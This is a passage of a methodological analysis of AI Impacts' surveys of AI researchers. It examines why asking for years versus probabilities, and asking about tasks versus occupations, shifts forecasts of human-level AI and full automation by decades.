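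For a one-sentence summary, Adamczewski suggests giving the 20% and 80% years, so that readers can see that the forecast is a spread of dates. He would rather not quote a 50% year at all. His advice is good for showing uncertainty, but the 50% year is the date that depends least on the averaging rule.

### Dates beyond the last question

Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so fitting one assumes that the respondent thinks the milestone will eventually happen. The survey had no question about this. But in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey that also used least-squares gamma fits, some participants explained in a comment box that their extreme answers meant the scenario would never happen or was impossible.

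The fitting can erase a respondent's stated view that the probability will never reach 90%. For example, a respondent might give a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 100, then answer "never" for 90%. The team records the last answer as 90% in 100,000,000 years. The best-fitting gamma curve goes through the first two points and reaches 90% after roughly 290 years. By year 100,000,000 it is at 100%, and the ten-point gap from the recorded answer adds only 0.01 to the squared-error loss.

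David's answers don't show whether he thinks HLMI is certain but slow to arrive, or has a 40% chance of never arriving. An analyst can represent the second view by multiplying a gamma curve by 0.6, so that it levels off at 60%. With k = 2 and θ = 12.5 years, this curve gives 11.5%, 28.5% and 49.7% at his three dates. That is closer to his answers than the ordinary gamma fit, though the extra adjustable number makes a close fit easier. If the analyst uses this curve for David and leaves Carla's alone, the median of their average moves only from 26.7 years to about 26. The 90% date goes from 84 years to never, because the average cannot rise above 80%.

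The published HLMI median of 2047 is 24 years after the survey. The half of the sample given the fixed-years format answered for dates on both sides of it, at 20 and 40 years. The 80% year of 2110 is 47 years after the last date they were asked about, so for them it relies on extrapolation. The early end has a milder version of this problem. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, four years after the survey, but the fixed-years questions start at ten years. For those respondents, the probability in 2027 depends on how the gamma curve rises from zero to their first answer.

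For FAOL, even the 50% year is an extrapolation for the half of the sample that got the fixed-years format. The last date in that format was 50 years away, and the median answer for it was a 10% chance. At least 15% of these people answered 0%, so they must also have given 0% for the two earlier dates. A gamma curve that stays flat for 50 years and then climbs fits three zeros as well as one that stays flat for a thousand, so the date at which such a person's curve rises depends on where the fitting software stops. Grace and colleagues put the 50% year for FAOL at 2116, 43 years after the last date these respondents were asked about. The 80% year of 2843 is 770 years after that date.

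## The gap between asking for a year and asking for a probability

The aggregate forecast for HLMI averages the answers of two groups of researchers, one asked for years and the other for probabilities. In 2023, the group asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while the group asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance by 2057. AI Impacts' best-known forecast, the combined date of 2047, would have been seven years earlier if the survey had asked only for years and ten years later if it had asked only for probabilities.

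AI Impacts publishes separate forecasts for HLMI (tasks) and FAOL (occupations), but almost all its charts combine answers given as years with answers given as probabilities. Adamczewski points out that anyone who objects to combining tasks with occupations should, to be consistent, also object to combining the two formats.

### A randomised comparison

AI Impacts chose each person's format at random, so the comparison is an experiment. It also randomised which questions people saw, independently of the format. The two groups should therefore contain similar people who answered a similar mix of questions.

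Chance can't account for the gap. The fixed-probabilities group's average curve passes 50% at 17 years, so it is above 50% at 20 years. The fixed-years group's average answer for 20 years was 34.7%, at least 15 percentage points lower. Each group had more than 800 people, so the standard error of the difference would be only 2.4 points even if half the respondents had answered 0% and the other half 100%.

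Data cleaning would have had too small an effect to explain the gap, though it could have unbalanced the groups after the random assignment, because people who fill in probabilities make different mistakes from people who fill in years. Even if the team had dropped 100 people from the fixed-years group who would all have given HLMI a 100% chance within 20 years, putting them back would raise the average answer only from 34.7% to about 42%.

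Nobody answered in both formats, so the experiment measures a difference between groups and can't show how much the format would have changed any one person's dates.

### What people wrote in the fixed-years format

Adamczewski tabulates the following answers for HLMI.

| HLMI within | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (2033) | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 years (2043) | 4% | 30% | 75% |
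| 40 years (2063) | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The disagreement is as striking here as in the other format. For 2063, even the middle 70% of answers cover most of the scale.

The formats are easiest to compare at 20 years. AI Impacts asked the fixed-years group how likely HLMI was within 20 years, by 2043, and the median answer was 30%. It asked the fixed-probabilities group how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, and the median answer was 20, so about half of that group thought HLMI at least 50% likely by 2043. Both medians come directly from the researchers' answers, so the gamma curves cannot have caused the gap.

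The two sets of answers can be compared at a few other points, where respondents of the same rank gave the same probability. In the table below, an "early" respondent expects HLMI sooner than about 85% of the group does, and a "late" one expects it later than about 85% do.

| Respondent and probability | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Median respondent, 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
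| Median respondent, 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| Early respondent, 50% | 7 years | 10 years |
| Late respondent, 10% | 20 years | 40 years |

In three of the four rows, the fixed-years date is twice as far away as the other group's. The fixed-years forecasts therefore look roughly like the other group's forecasts stretched over double the time, rather than delayed by a set number of years. The ratios are probably exactly two only because people favour round answers such as 10%, 50% and 20 years. The two formats' answers are closest among the people who expect HLMI soonest.

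These raw medians of 20 and 40 years are a different statistic from the 17 and 34 years in the published comparison, which come from averaging fitted curves. The second figure is double the first in both pairs, but comparing the fitted 17 with the raw 40 would inflate the gap to 23 years. The fitted figure of 34 depends little on the choice of curve. The average fixed-years answer was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 35 years.

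The 17-year gap between the two question formats is larger than the 11-year difference between respondents who studied in Asia and the rest, but it is small next to the disagreement among people who saw the same question. If dates are compared by ratio, so that the step from 10 years to 20 counts the same as the step from 20 to 40, the format accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in even-chance dates. This estimate assumes that answers are equally spread out in both formats.

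### Retail sales and full automation

The question format matters a great deal for forecasts about retail sales, a single familiar job, as well as for forecasts about HLMI, which covers every human task. Adamczewski finds that the median fixed-years answer was a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's whole job by 2043. Among people asked in the fixed-probabilities format, someone with that same forecast would have been on the edge of the most sceptical 15%.

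About 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities format gave the job at least an even chance of being automatable by 2043. In the fixed-years format, somewhere between half and three-quarters did, since the median answer was 50% and the 25th percentile was 30%.

The later dates follow the same pattern. The median answer in the fixed-years format was a 90% probability by 2073. In the fixed-probabilities format, even the respondent at the 85th percentile gave a year well before 2073 for a 90% probability.

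The gap is less uniform for FAOL. The median respondent put a 10% chance of FAOL 40 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 50 years away in the fixed-years format, a much smaller ratio than for HLMI. But respondents who expect FAOL early gave a 50% chance of it within 20 years in one format and 30% in the other, a difference as large as the one between the HLMI medians. These figures are less precise than those for HLMI because fewer than half as many people answered the FAOL question.

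### From 2016 to 2024

The gap has been present since the first round. Writing about the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues call the two formats "logically equivalent" but say that respondents did not treat them that way. The researchers saw an effect of format in all their prediction questions and in the pilot studies.

The article plots a separate HLMI curve for each format but doesn't state the two even-chance dates. Grace and colleagues did, however, regress the logarithm of the number of years until each person's even-chance date on the format, controlling for gender, citations, seniority and region. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34, which means that the fixed-years dates were about 1.4 times as far away (e^0.34 ≈ 1.4), with a 95% confidence interval from just above 1 to almost 2. On their own, the 2016 HLMI answers are therefore weak evidence of a gap and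 give little indication of its size. Stronger evidence that the effect was real in that round is that it appeared in every other prediction question.

Psychologists had already documented differences between the two formats, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two. After early rounds showed that answers depended on how the questions were asked, AI Impacts kept every version in later surveys.

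The averaging also affects comparisons with other surveys. Recent HLMI surveys before ESPAI used fixed probabilities, the format that gives earlier dates. That format, along with an easier milestone, may partly explain why Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 ESPAI forecast.

For 2022, Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gives even-chance dates for each format. Together with the 2023 figures from Grace and colleagues, they allow a direct comparison:

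| Round | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Both combined | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 years | 46 years | 37 years | 17 years | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 17 years | 34 years | 24 years | 17 years | 2.0 |

The gap was 17 years in both rounds, so the ratio grew as the forecasts became shorter. The match may be a coincidence, because the 2022 sample was much smaller and its two figures are less certain.

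Between the two rounds, the waiting time fell by 12 years in both formats, so the format had almost no effect on the measured change in opinion, despite its large effect on the date. Grace and colleagues tested the change among people in the fixed-probabilities format, who had stated their even-chance dates directly. Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers, gave a drop of 12.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4.

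Grace and colleagues also note that even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. This is a demanding test of whether opinion had moved, because fixed-years answers run later and the combined figure also includes fixed-probabilities answers, which run earlier. But 34 years is longer than the 29 years that the fixed-probabilities group gave in 2022, so changing the format made more difference to the forecast than the time between the two surveys did.

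The announcement of the 2024 results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has no separate dates for the two formats.

### Tasks expected within a few years

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and translating languages, and the question format affected those forecasts too. Grace and colleagues say the fixed-years format systematically produced later dates in 2022 and 2023 as well. They publish separate dates by format only for HLMI, so the size of the gap for near-term tasks is less clear.

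If the factor of two applied to every task, the gap in years would shrink as a task came closer. A task forecast to be four years away in one format would be forecast to be eight years away in the other. That four-year gap is less striking than a 17-year one, but it could matter more to someone planning for the next decade.

The fixed-years format is also poorly suited to measuring such differences. Its first date is 10 years away, but in 2023 the aggregate forecast gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by then. For most tasks, the even-chance date therefore depends on the fitted gamma curve, as does the early end of the HLMI forecast. Comparing the two groups' probabilities at 10 years would avoid this, as comparing them at 20 years does for HLMI.

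### A survey that found no gap

Researchers' forecasts do not always differ by format. In May 2024, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public on when AI might have subjective experience, asking each person for either years or probabilities. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%. These dates did not differ significantly between formats (p = .882).

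The AI researchers' raw median answers were:

| Format | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 1% in 2024 | 25% by 2034 | 70% by 2100 |
| Fixed probabilities | 10% by 2030 | 50% by 2050 | 90% by 2100 |

When asked for a probability, the median researcher gave 70% by 2100, but when asked for the year that would bring a 90% chance, the median answer was also 2100. This 20-point gap is in the same direction as the HLMI gap at 20 years. In 2034 the difference seems to go the other way. A straight line between the fixed-probabilities answers for 2030 and 2050 gives about 18% in 2034, compared with the 25% that people gave when asked about that date. If the curves cross like this, they can have similar 50% dates and still differ on either side, which a test that compares only the 50% dates would miss.

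The gap at 2100 is not clear evidence of an ESPAI-style effect either, because people in the fixed-probabilities format could not answer "never". The survey team warns that this may have made their forecasts earlier and less reliable. On average, the researchers gave a 29% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience. Anyone who puts that chance above 10% does not think such systems are 90% likely by any date, but this format required them to enter one. ESPAI respondents could write "never", so the lack of that option cannot explain the HLMI gap.

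The dates a survey asks about also affect the result. In ESPAI's fixed-years format, the median answers for HLMI were 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years, so there is little doubt about the 50% date. In the subjective experience survey, the median answer passes 50% somewhere between 2034 and 2100, so the estimated date depends on the curve used. A straight line through the two median answers reaches 50% in 2071, while a Weibull curve starting in 2024 reaches it in 2059. Other smooth curves could reach it around 2050, the median date in the other format. The similarity of the fitted dates therefore depends partly on how the team drew the curves.

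The test also seems to have covered more than the AI researchers. It was a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks everyone's 50% date and checks whether one format's ranks are systematically higher. The test statistic was 154,202, but the maximum for 582 people split evenly between two formats is about 127,000, so the test must have included members of the public. Their answers could hide a gap among the researchers if they differed between formats in the opposite direction.

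A small sample is not a good explanation for the null result. Suppose the fixed-dates format had doubled the time to the 50% date, as the fixed-years format did for HLMI, and opinions were about as spread out as they are for HLMI. A randomly chosen person who answered for fixed dates would then have a later 50% date than a randomly chosen person from the other format about 70% of the time. With hundreds of people in each format, the test would almost certainly have detected that difference. The actual p-value of .882 corresponds to a figure very close to 50%, rather than 70%.

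So the result is good evidence that the format does not double the 50% date for every question about the future of AI, at least in a sample that includes the public. It does not cast doubt on the HLMI gap, which is visible in the raw answers and appeared in more than one round. The two surveys differ in topic, in the dates they offered and in their treatment of "never", and any of these differences could explain why only one has a gap. To separate these explanations, a survey team would have to ask everyone about the same milestone while randomly varying the dates and the "never" option.

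## Why the two formats give different answers

Psychologists have long known that people describe their uncertainty differently when they fill in a value than when they fill in a probability. Most of their experiments are about how wide people's ranges are, but the main puzzle in the ESPAI data is that one format gives later dates than the other. The explanations with the most experimental support therefore don't explain this gap well, and the ones that explain it better have been tested little on AI forecasts.

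Carla is the invented respondent who gave the median fixed-probabilities answers. The curve fitted to her answers shows the probabilities she would have given in the other format, so the two formats can be compared at the same dates.

| HLMI within | Carla's curve | Median fixed-years answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 82% | 50% |

The fixed-years answers are lower at all three dates, so an explanation has to account for a shift of the whole curve, not just a difference in width. If the two groups agreed on the central date and differed only in how sure they were, the less certain group would give higher probabilities for early dates and lower ones for late dates.

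### Producing a range and judging one

People tend to be far too confident when they produce a range themselves. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, note that when people give ranges they are 100% sure of, often only about 40% of the ranges contain the right answer. People are much more realistic when someone else supplies the range and they only judge how likely it is to contain the answer.

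An older explanation is anchoring, the habit of starting from one number and adjusting too little. Tversky and Kahneman applied it to ranges in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*. They proposed that a person starts from a best guess, moves up and down to find the two ends, and stops too soon in both directions.

Hansson and colleagues explain the same narrowness without assuming any faulty adjustment. In their *naïve sampling model*, a person asked for the population of Burma recalls a few other Asian countries, say four, and treats them as representative. The person produces a 50% range by taking the middle half of the four populations, and judges a given range by counting how many of the four fall inside it.

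Counting works reasonably well with a small sample, because the share of remembered countries inside a range is about right on average. Taking the ends of a range from the sample works badly, because four countries seldom include the extremes and the range comes out too narrow. The four may also be larger or smaller than Asian countries in general, which puts the range in the wrong place. For a bell-shaped distribution, a 50% range based on four cases would contain 39% of true values if it were centred correctly, and 34% when the error in its position is included. When Hansson and colleagues simulated the process with the populations of 188 countries, ranges based on three remembered countries and meant to contain the answer with 100% certainty did so only half the time.

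They then tested the model on 40 undergraduates. Twenty produced 50%, 75% and 100% ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 ranges at each level. The other twenty saw those same ranges and judged the probability that each was correct. The students who judged ranges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points, and those who produced them were significantly more so. When the judges later produced their own ranges for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first group, so the difference came from the task, not the students. The psychologists ran two more experiments in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) and found that judging ranges instead of producing them almost removed the overconfidence. They set out the full theory in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007).

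The fixed-probabilities format resembles asking for a range, since the 10% and 90% years are the ends of an 80% range, but ESPAI asks for each year separately. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that when people gave both ends of an 80% range together, 39% of the ranges contained the right answer. When they answered a separate question about each end, 57% did. ESPAI's ranges are therefore probably too narrow, but less so than those in many laboratory studies.

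None of this changes the median of a forecast. Suppose a researcher thinks of four ways that AI research could go, which would lead to HLMI in 10, 15, 30 and 60 years. The researcher would put the even-chance date somewhere between 15 and 30 years away. That agrees with the answer they would give for the probability within 20 years, which is 50% because two of the four scenarios arrive by then. The four scenarios might happen to be too optimistic or too pessimistic, but that could happen equally often in either format.

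The survey in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* seems to fit the naïve sampling model better, because its fixed-dates answers are higher than the other format's in 2034 and lower in 2100. A difference in width alone could produce this pattern, though the missing "never" option could also explain the gap in 2100.

For HLMI, there is little sign that the two formats give ranges of different widths once the shift is taken into account. In both formats, the median year for a 50% chance is four times as far away as the median year for a 10% chance (20 years and 5 years in one format, 40 and 10 in the other). The upper half of the range is harder to compare because the median fixed-years answer never exceeds 50%. These medians can also come from different people, so they are only a rough guide to the width of any individual's range.

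### Which format does better on questions with known answers

Decision analysts, who help organisations put probabilities on uncertain quantities, compare the formats because they need to know which one to use. In 1978, David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards compared several procedures on almanac questions and found that asking for values at fixed probabilities did worse than asking for probabilities or odds at fixed values.

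*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found a similar but smaller difference. In one method, people chose a value to match a fixed probability shown on a wheel, and in the other, they gave probabilities for fixed values. Fixed values had a "slight but consistent" advantage in accuracy and precision, and people's answers were more often in a logically possible order. The fixed-value method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. This small advantage may not carry over to a survey like ESPAI, which has no wheel or interviewer.

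More recent evidence points the other way, though it concerns a different kind of quality. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people recruited online to forecast quantities such as the dollar-rouble exchange rate on a date in May 2024. In the fixed-probabilities format, people gave the values for 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In the fixed-values format, they divided 100% among five price bands. Everyone used both formats over a series of surveys.

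Scores showed much more clearly who was good at forecasting when the probabilities were fixed than when the values were. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities, but only 0.26 with fixed values. Scores from the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy with fixed probabilities and 17% with fixed values.

This doesn't mean that people's forecasts were more accurate with fixed probabilities. A measure can rank people correctly even when its readings are wrong, as a bathroom scale does if it always reads two kilos too high. Part of the difference also comes from the scoring. In simulated data, Zhu and colleagues found that the fixed-values scores fell in a narrow range when a quantity turned out about as expected, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters from poor ones. Some of their participants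 also misunderstood the fixed-probabilities questions and entered values in reverse order, or values that rose and then fell.

Other research also supports asking about the whole range of outcomes. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* reports three experiments with a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), in which people see all possible outcomes divided into intervals and give a probability for each. Their answers were significantly less overconfident than ordinary ranges, whether the intervals were coarse or fine. In a dissertation on SPIES, Haran found that the method sometimes removed the overconfidence entirely. The fixed-years format is a partial version of SPIES. It asks about three dates but doesn't show the period after the last one, so respondents have to work out for themselves that any remaining probability belongs there.

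On balance, the experiments slightly favour fixed values for well-calibrated ranges, but they don't show which format places the middle of an HLMI forecast more accurately. Errors on an almanac question may fall on either side of an answer that the experimenter can look up, whereas HLMI can only be in the future, so a person who overlooks possibilities will mostly overlook late ones. When the ESPAI team wrote up the 2016 survey, they had found no clear guidance on which format is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues still combine answers from both in the results they display.

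The same survey also supports an estimate that uses neither format. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the fixed-probabilities answer for HLMI and far from the fixed-years one. But this projection can't settle which format is right, because it covers one area at a time and assumes that progress doesn't accelerate, while HLMI requires machines to be better than humans at everything.

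### The dates in the question

A respondent may treat the dates in a question as a hint. Someone asked about 10, 20 and 40 years could reasonably think the organisers believe HLMI might arrive in that period, and so give the middle date a probability near 50%.

*Partition dependence* is a more exact version of this idea. People who have little idea what to think tend to spread their belief evenly over whatever intervals they are given. Three dates divide the future into four intervals: up to 10 years, 10 to 20, 20 to 40, and later or never. An even spread puts 25% in each, so the cumulative answers for the three dates would be 25%, 50% and 75%.

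People with some opinion of their own might end up between that opinion and the even spread:

answer = w × even spread + (1 − w) × own belief

The number w, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the intervals influence the person. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so Carla's curve can represent what the fixed-years group would have said without this influence.

| HLMI within | Even spread | Carla's curve | Median fixed-years answer |
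|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 25% | 24% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 75% | 82% | 50% |

Partition dependence can't have produced the HLMI gap. The even spread is almost the same as Carla's curve, so the size of w hardly matters. At 20 years both are 50%, so any mixture of the two is also 50%, but the median answer was 30%.

The explanation that the intervals offered influenced the answers fails more clearly for full automation of labor (FAOL). According to Adamczewski, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format were 40 years for a 10% chance and 70 years for a 50% chance, so a straight line between them gives about 23% at 50 years. The fixed-years question asked about 10, 20 and 50 years, and spreading the answers evenly would give 25%, 50% and 75%. Any influence from the intervals should therefore have raised the 50-year answer above 23%, but the median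 was 10%.

For jobs and tasks that researchers expect soon, partition dependence would make forecasts later in the fixed-years format, which matches the actual gap. Most people in the fixed-probabilities format gave a date less than 20 years away for a 50% chance of automating a retail salesperson's job. That implies a probability above 50% at 20 years, which an even spread would pull down towards 50%. If the offered dates were the main cause of the gap, the fixed-years format would give later forecasts for near milestones and earlier ones for distant milestones, but ESPAI respondents gave later forecasts in that format for both.

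Carla's answers may themselves be too early. In that case, the intervals would be raising the fixed-years answers above what respondents believe, and the gap between the two formats would be even larger without that effect.

### Starting from today

The present can act as an anchor even when the question doesn't provide one. Someone asked for a year may start from today, move forward until the date seems about right, and stop too early, which makes their forecast too soon. Someone asked for a probability may start from the chance that HLMI already exists, which is close to 0%, and adjust upwards too little. Their probability for each date is then too low, which makes their forecast too late.

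Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir have studied how people anchor on the present when they judge time and distance. Applying this to both ESPAI formats is a conjecture, but it would explain why the fixed-years forecasts are later for every kind of milestone. It can also produce a gap of about the right size. Suppose everyone believes HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 28 years, with a curve of the same shape as Carla's, but goes only 70% of the way from the present to the answer they would have given on reflection.

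| Question | Belief | 70% of the way | Median answer in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% | 7 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Years until 50% | 28 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| Years until 90% | 72 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 36% | 25% | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 67% | 47% | 50% |

One belief and one habit together give answers close to all six medians. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the 28 years and the 70% were chosen to fit the medians. The first three rows would match for any belief with the same shape as Carla's and a suitable percentage, so only the last three rows are a test, and that test is easy to pass.

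The conjecture fits the FAOL answers less well. If people asked for years had gone only 70% of the way to the number they believed, their median answer of 40 years for a 10% chance would mean they believed about 57 years. People in the fixed-years format would then believe that the chance of FAOL within 50 years was below 10% and would write down less than 7%, but their median answer was 10%.

The survey on subjective experience also counts against this explanation. In its fixed-dates format, researchers first gave a probability for 2024, the year of the survey, and their median answer was 1%. Starting near zero should have encouraged them to give later probabilities that were too low, but their median probability for 2034 was higher than the other format implied.

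A related possibility is that people judge delays differently from dates. In 2023, "twenty-five years from now" may have seemed nearer or further away than "2048", even though they meant the same thing. This can't explain the ESPAI gap on its own, because both ESPAI formats count years from the time of the survey. It could help explain why the subjective experience survey had no significant gap, since that survey used calendar years in its fixed-date questions.

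### Doubt that it will ever happen

A researcher who thinks HLMI may be impossible can easily say so in the fixed-years format by giving low probabilities for every date. In the other format, the same researcher has to write "never" in a box meant for a number of years, which makes it tempting to set the doubt aside and answer the slightly different question of when HLMI will arrive if it does.

The effect is simple to calculate. Let q be the chance that HLMI ever arrives, and let G(t) be the chance that it arrives within t years if it arrives at all. The overall probability is then:

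F(t) = q × G(t)

People who ignore their doubt when giving years report dates from G, while people who give probabilities report F. If Carla's curve is G and q is 60%, the fixed-years answers should be 14%, 30% and 49%. The actual medians were 10%, 30% and 50%. No other explanation with a single adjustable number fits the HLMI medians as well.

But if q is 60%, a typical AI researcher sees a 40% chance that machines will never be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a lot of doubt about feasibility with no time limit. In the subjective experience survey, the median researcher gave only a 10% chance that AI systems would never have subjective experience, even though many philosophers consider this impossible in principle. If q is 90%, doubt lowers Carla's 50% at 20 years only to 45%, a quarter of the way to the observed 30%.

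The fixed-probabilities group also included very few people who openly doubted that HLMI would ever arrive. Anyone who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it never will should answer "never" when asked for the 90% year. Judging by the mean of the answers to that question, no more than four of the 875 respondents did. Since respondents were assigned to the groups at random, serious doubts should be equally common in both. Either such doubts are rare and can't explain much of the gap, or nearly everyone who had them left them out when asked for a year.

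The forecasts for retail sales suggest that doubt about whether machines will ever be able to do the job doesn't fully explain the difference between the formats. Half of the people in the fixed-years format gave at least a 90% chance that machines would be able to do it by 2073. They can't have put more than a 10% chance on it never happening, and that much doubt lowers a probability by at most ten percentage points. Yet the fixed-years group's median answer for 2043 was only 50%, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the chance at 50% or higher by that year.

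People may overlook late arrivals as well as impossibility. A researcher who starts from a plausible story about how HLMI gets built thinks less readily of delays, such as a long war or a technical dead end. Asking about a fixed date might prompt the researcher to think about what could go wrong before then. People in the SPIES experiments, who had to consider every outcome, also became less sure of their first guesses. Considering more outcomes widens the range at both ends for most quantities, but for a future event it mainly adds later dates, because the event can't happen before today. That would move the median later as well as widen the range.

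### How people use the probability scale

Rounding probably doesn't explain the difference between the formats. A person who thinks the chance is 34% will probably write 30% or 35%, but rounding to the nearest ten moves an answer by at most five points, and the formats differ by about 20 points at 20 years. Rounding years can move a date further, since someone thinking of 15 or 25 years might write 20, but there is no reason for it to make forecasts earlier more often than later.

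Some people also write "50%" to mean they have no idea. This would pull the fixed-years answers towards 50% at every date. Compared with Carla's curve, the 10-year answer should rise from 24%, the 20-year answer should stay the same, and the 40-year answer should fall from 82%, but only the last of these happened. For FAOL, where ignorance ought to be greatest, the median answer at 50 years was 10%, so few people can have been using 50% this way.

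A similar problem may affect the other format. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, found that people asked for ranges at different levels of confidence felt equally confident in all of them. If ESPAI respondents don't take the percentages literally either, they may read the 10%, 50% and 90% questions as requests for an early date, a best guess and a late date. But Hansson and colleagues' students gave wider ranges when the required probability was higher, so people don't ignore the percentages completely.

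Respondents who read "even chance" as "best guess" could give earlier dates. Forecasts for HLMI tend to have a long tail of late dates, which puts the most likely year before the median. On the gamma curve fitted to the median fixed-years answers, the most likely time is about 12 years away and the median is 39 years away. A respondent with that belief who named a year between the two could be close to the fixed-probabilities median of 20 years. This can't be the full explanation, because the formats also differ by a factor of two at the 10% point, where nobody is asked for a best guess.

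### An experiment that could separate the explanations

AI Impacts' random assignment shows that the format matters, but testing why it matters would require varying other features of the questions too. A survey could do this with about as many people as answered the HLMI question in 2023.

Half of the respondents would get each format, as before. In the fixed-years half, some people would see 10, 20 and 40 years and others 20, 40 and 80. The two sets share two dates, so analysts could compare the raw answers without fitting a curve. The answer at 20 years would be the same in both groups if the offered dates have no influence, but would fall from 50% in the first group to 25% in the second if people spread their belief evenly across the periods these dates mark off.

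In both halves, a random group would first give the probability that HLMI will *ever* be feasible. The fixed-probabilities version would also have a "never" button, so that respondents don't have to type "never" into a number field. Another random group would answer in reverse order, starting with the 90% year or the most distant date, which should weaken any tendency to start from today. A final group would name the single most likely year before giving an even-chance date, to make clear that these are different questions.

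A few weeks later, everyone would answer again in the other format. People who had given years would be asked about their own even-chance year, without being reminded that it was theirs. For example, someone who had answered 2050 would be asked how likely HLMI is by 2050, and would say 50% if they were consistent. If typical answers were closer to 30%, the gap would exist within individuals, which comparing groups can't reveal. These people could also judge their entire earlier 10–90% range, much as Hansson and colleagues' students judged other people's ranges.

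| Explanation | What it can change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People produce ranges that are too narrow | Mainly width | People later give their own 10–90% range less than 80%, but still give their even-chance date about 50% |
| The offered dates act as a guide | Median and width | The answer at 20 years depends on which other dates are offered |
| People stop too close to today | Median and width | Reversing the order brings the two formats together |
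| People leave out doubt when giving years | Median and late end | Asking about "never" first makes the fixed-probabilities dates later |
| People use 50% to mean "don't know" | Mainly width | Answers of 50% are common at every date, whichever dates are offered |
| People give a best guess instead of an even-chance date | Median | Asking for the most likely year first makes the even-chance date later |

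With 800 people in the fixed-years format, the test of each main change would compare about 400 people with 400 others. If the answers at 20 years were as spread out as in 2023, the standard error of each comparison would be about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a change that removed half of the 20-point gap. More than one change might remove that much, since the same person can leave out doubt and also stop too close to today.

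## The gap between automating all tasks and automating all occupations

The HLMI forecast shifts by about 70 years when the organisers ask about occupations instead of tasks, compared with 17 years when they ask for probabilities instead of years. In all three rounds that Grace and colleagues compare, the aggregate forecast is that machines will be able to do every task more than 60 years before they can do every job.

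| Round | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast came one year closer while the FAOL forecast receded by 28 years, which is odd if researchers have a single belief about human-level AI. The FAOL forecast then came 48 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since Grace and colleagues found it significant among the people who answered with years (p = .0052). But its exact size means little because the 50% year for FAOL depends heavily on extrapolated curves. When Adamczewski reran the published method on the 2023 answers, he got 2110 instead of 2116.

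### Why the two dates should match

Grace and colleagues expected the answers to be close because an occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood, calms patients and decides whom to see first. Once machines can do each of these things better and more cheaply, they can do the nurse's job. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL.

Machines might be able to do every job before they can do every task, but not the other way round. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, therefore describes FAOL as "logically required to be before HLMI". On a graph, the FAOL curve should be at or above the HLMI curve in every year. But the actual FAOL curve is below the HLMI curve, so both the direction and the size of the gap are puzzling.

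AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so differences between the groups can't explain the gap. But the questions differed in their wording, in whether they ruled out a major disruption to science, and in what came before them, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes.

### What people wrote about full automation

Adamczewski tabulates the 2023 answers for FAOL. The last column has the median answers for HLMI.

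| Question | FAOL, 15th percentile | FAOL, median | FAOL, 85th percentile | HLMI, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 10 | 40 | 100 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 | 200 | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 35 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | not asked | not asked | not asked | 50% |
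| Chance within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | not asked |

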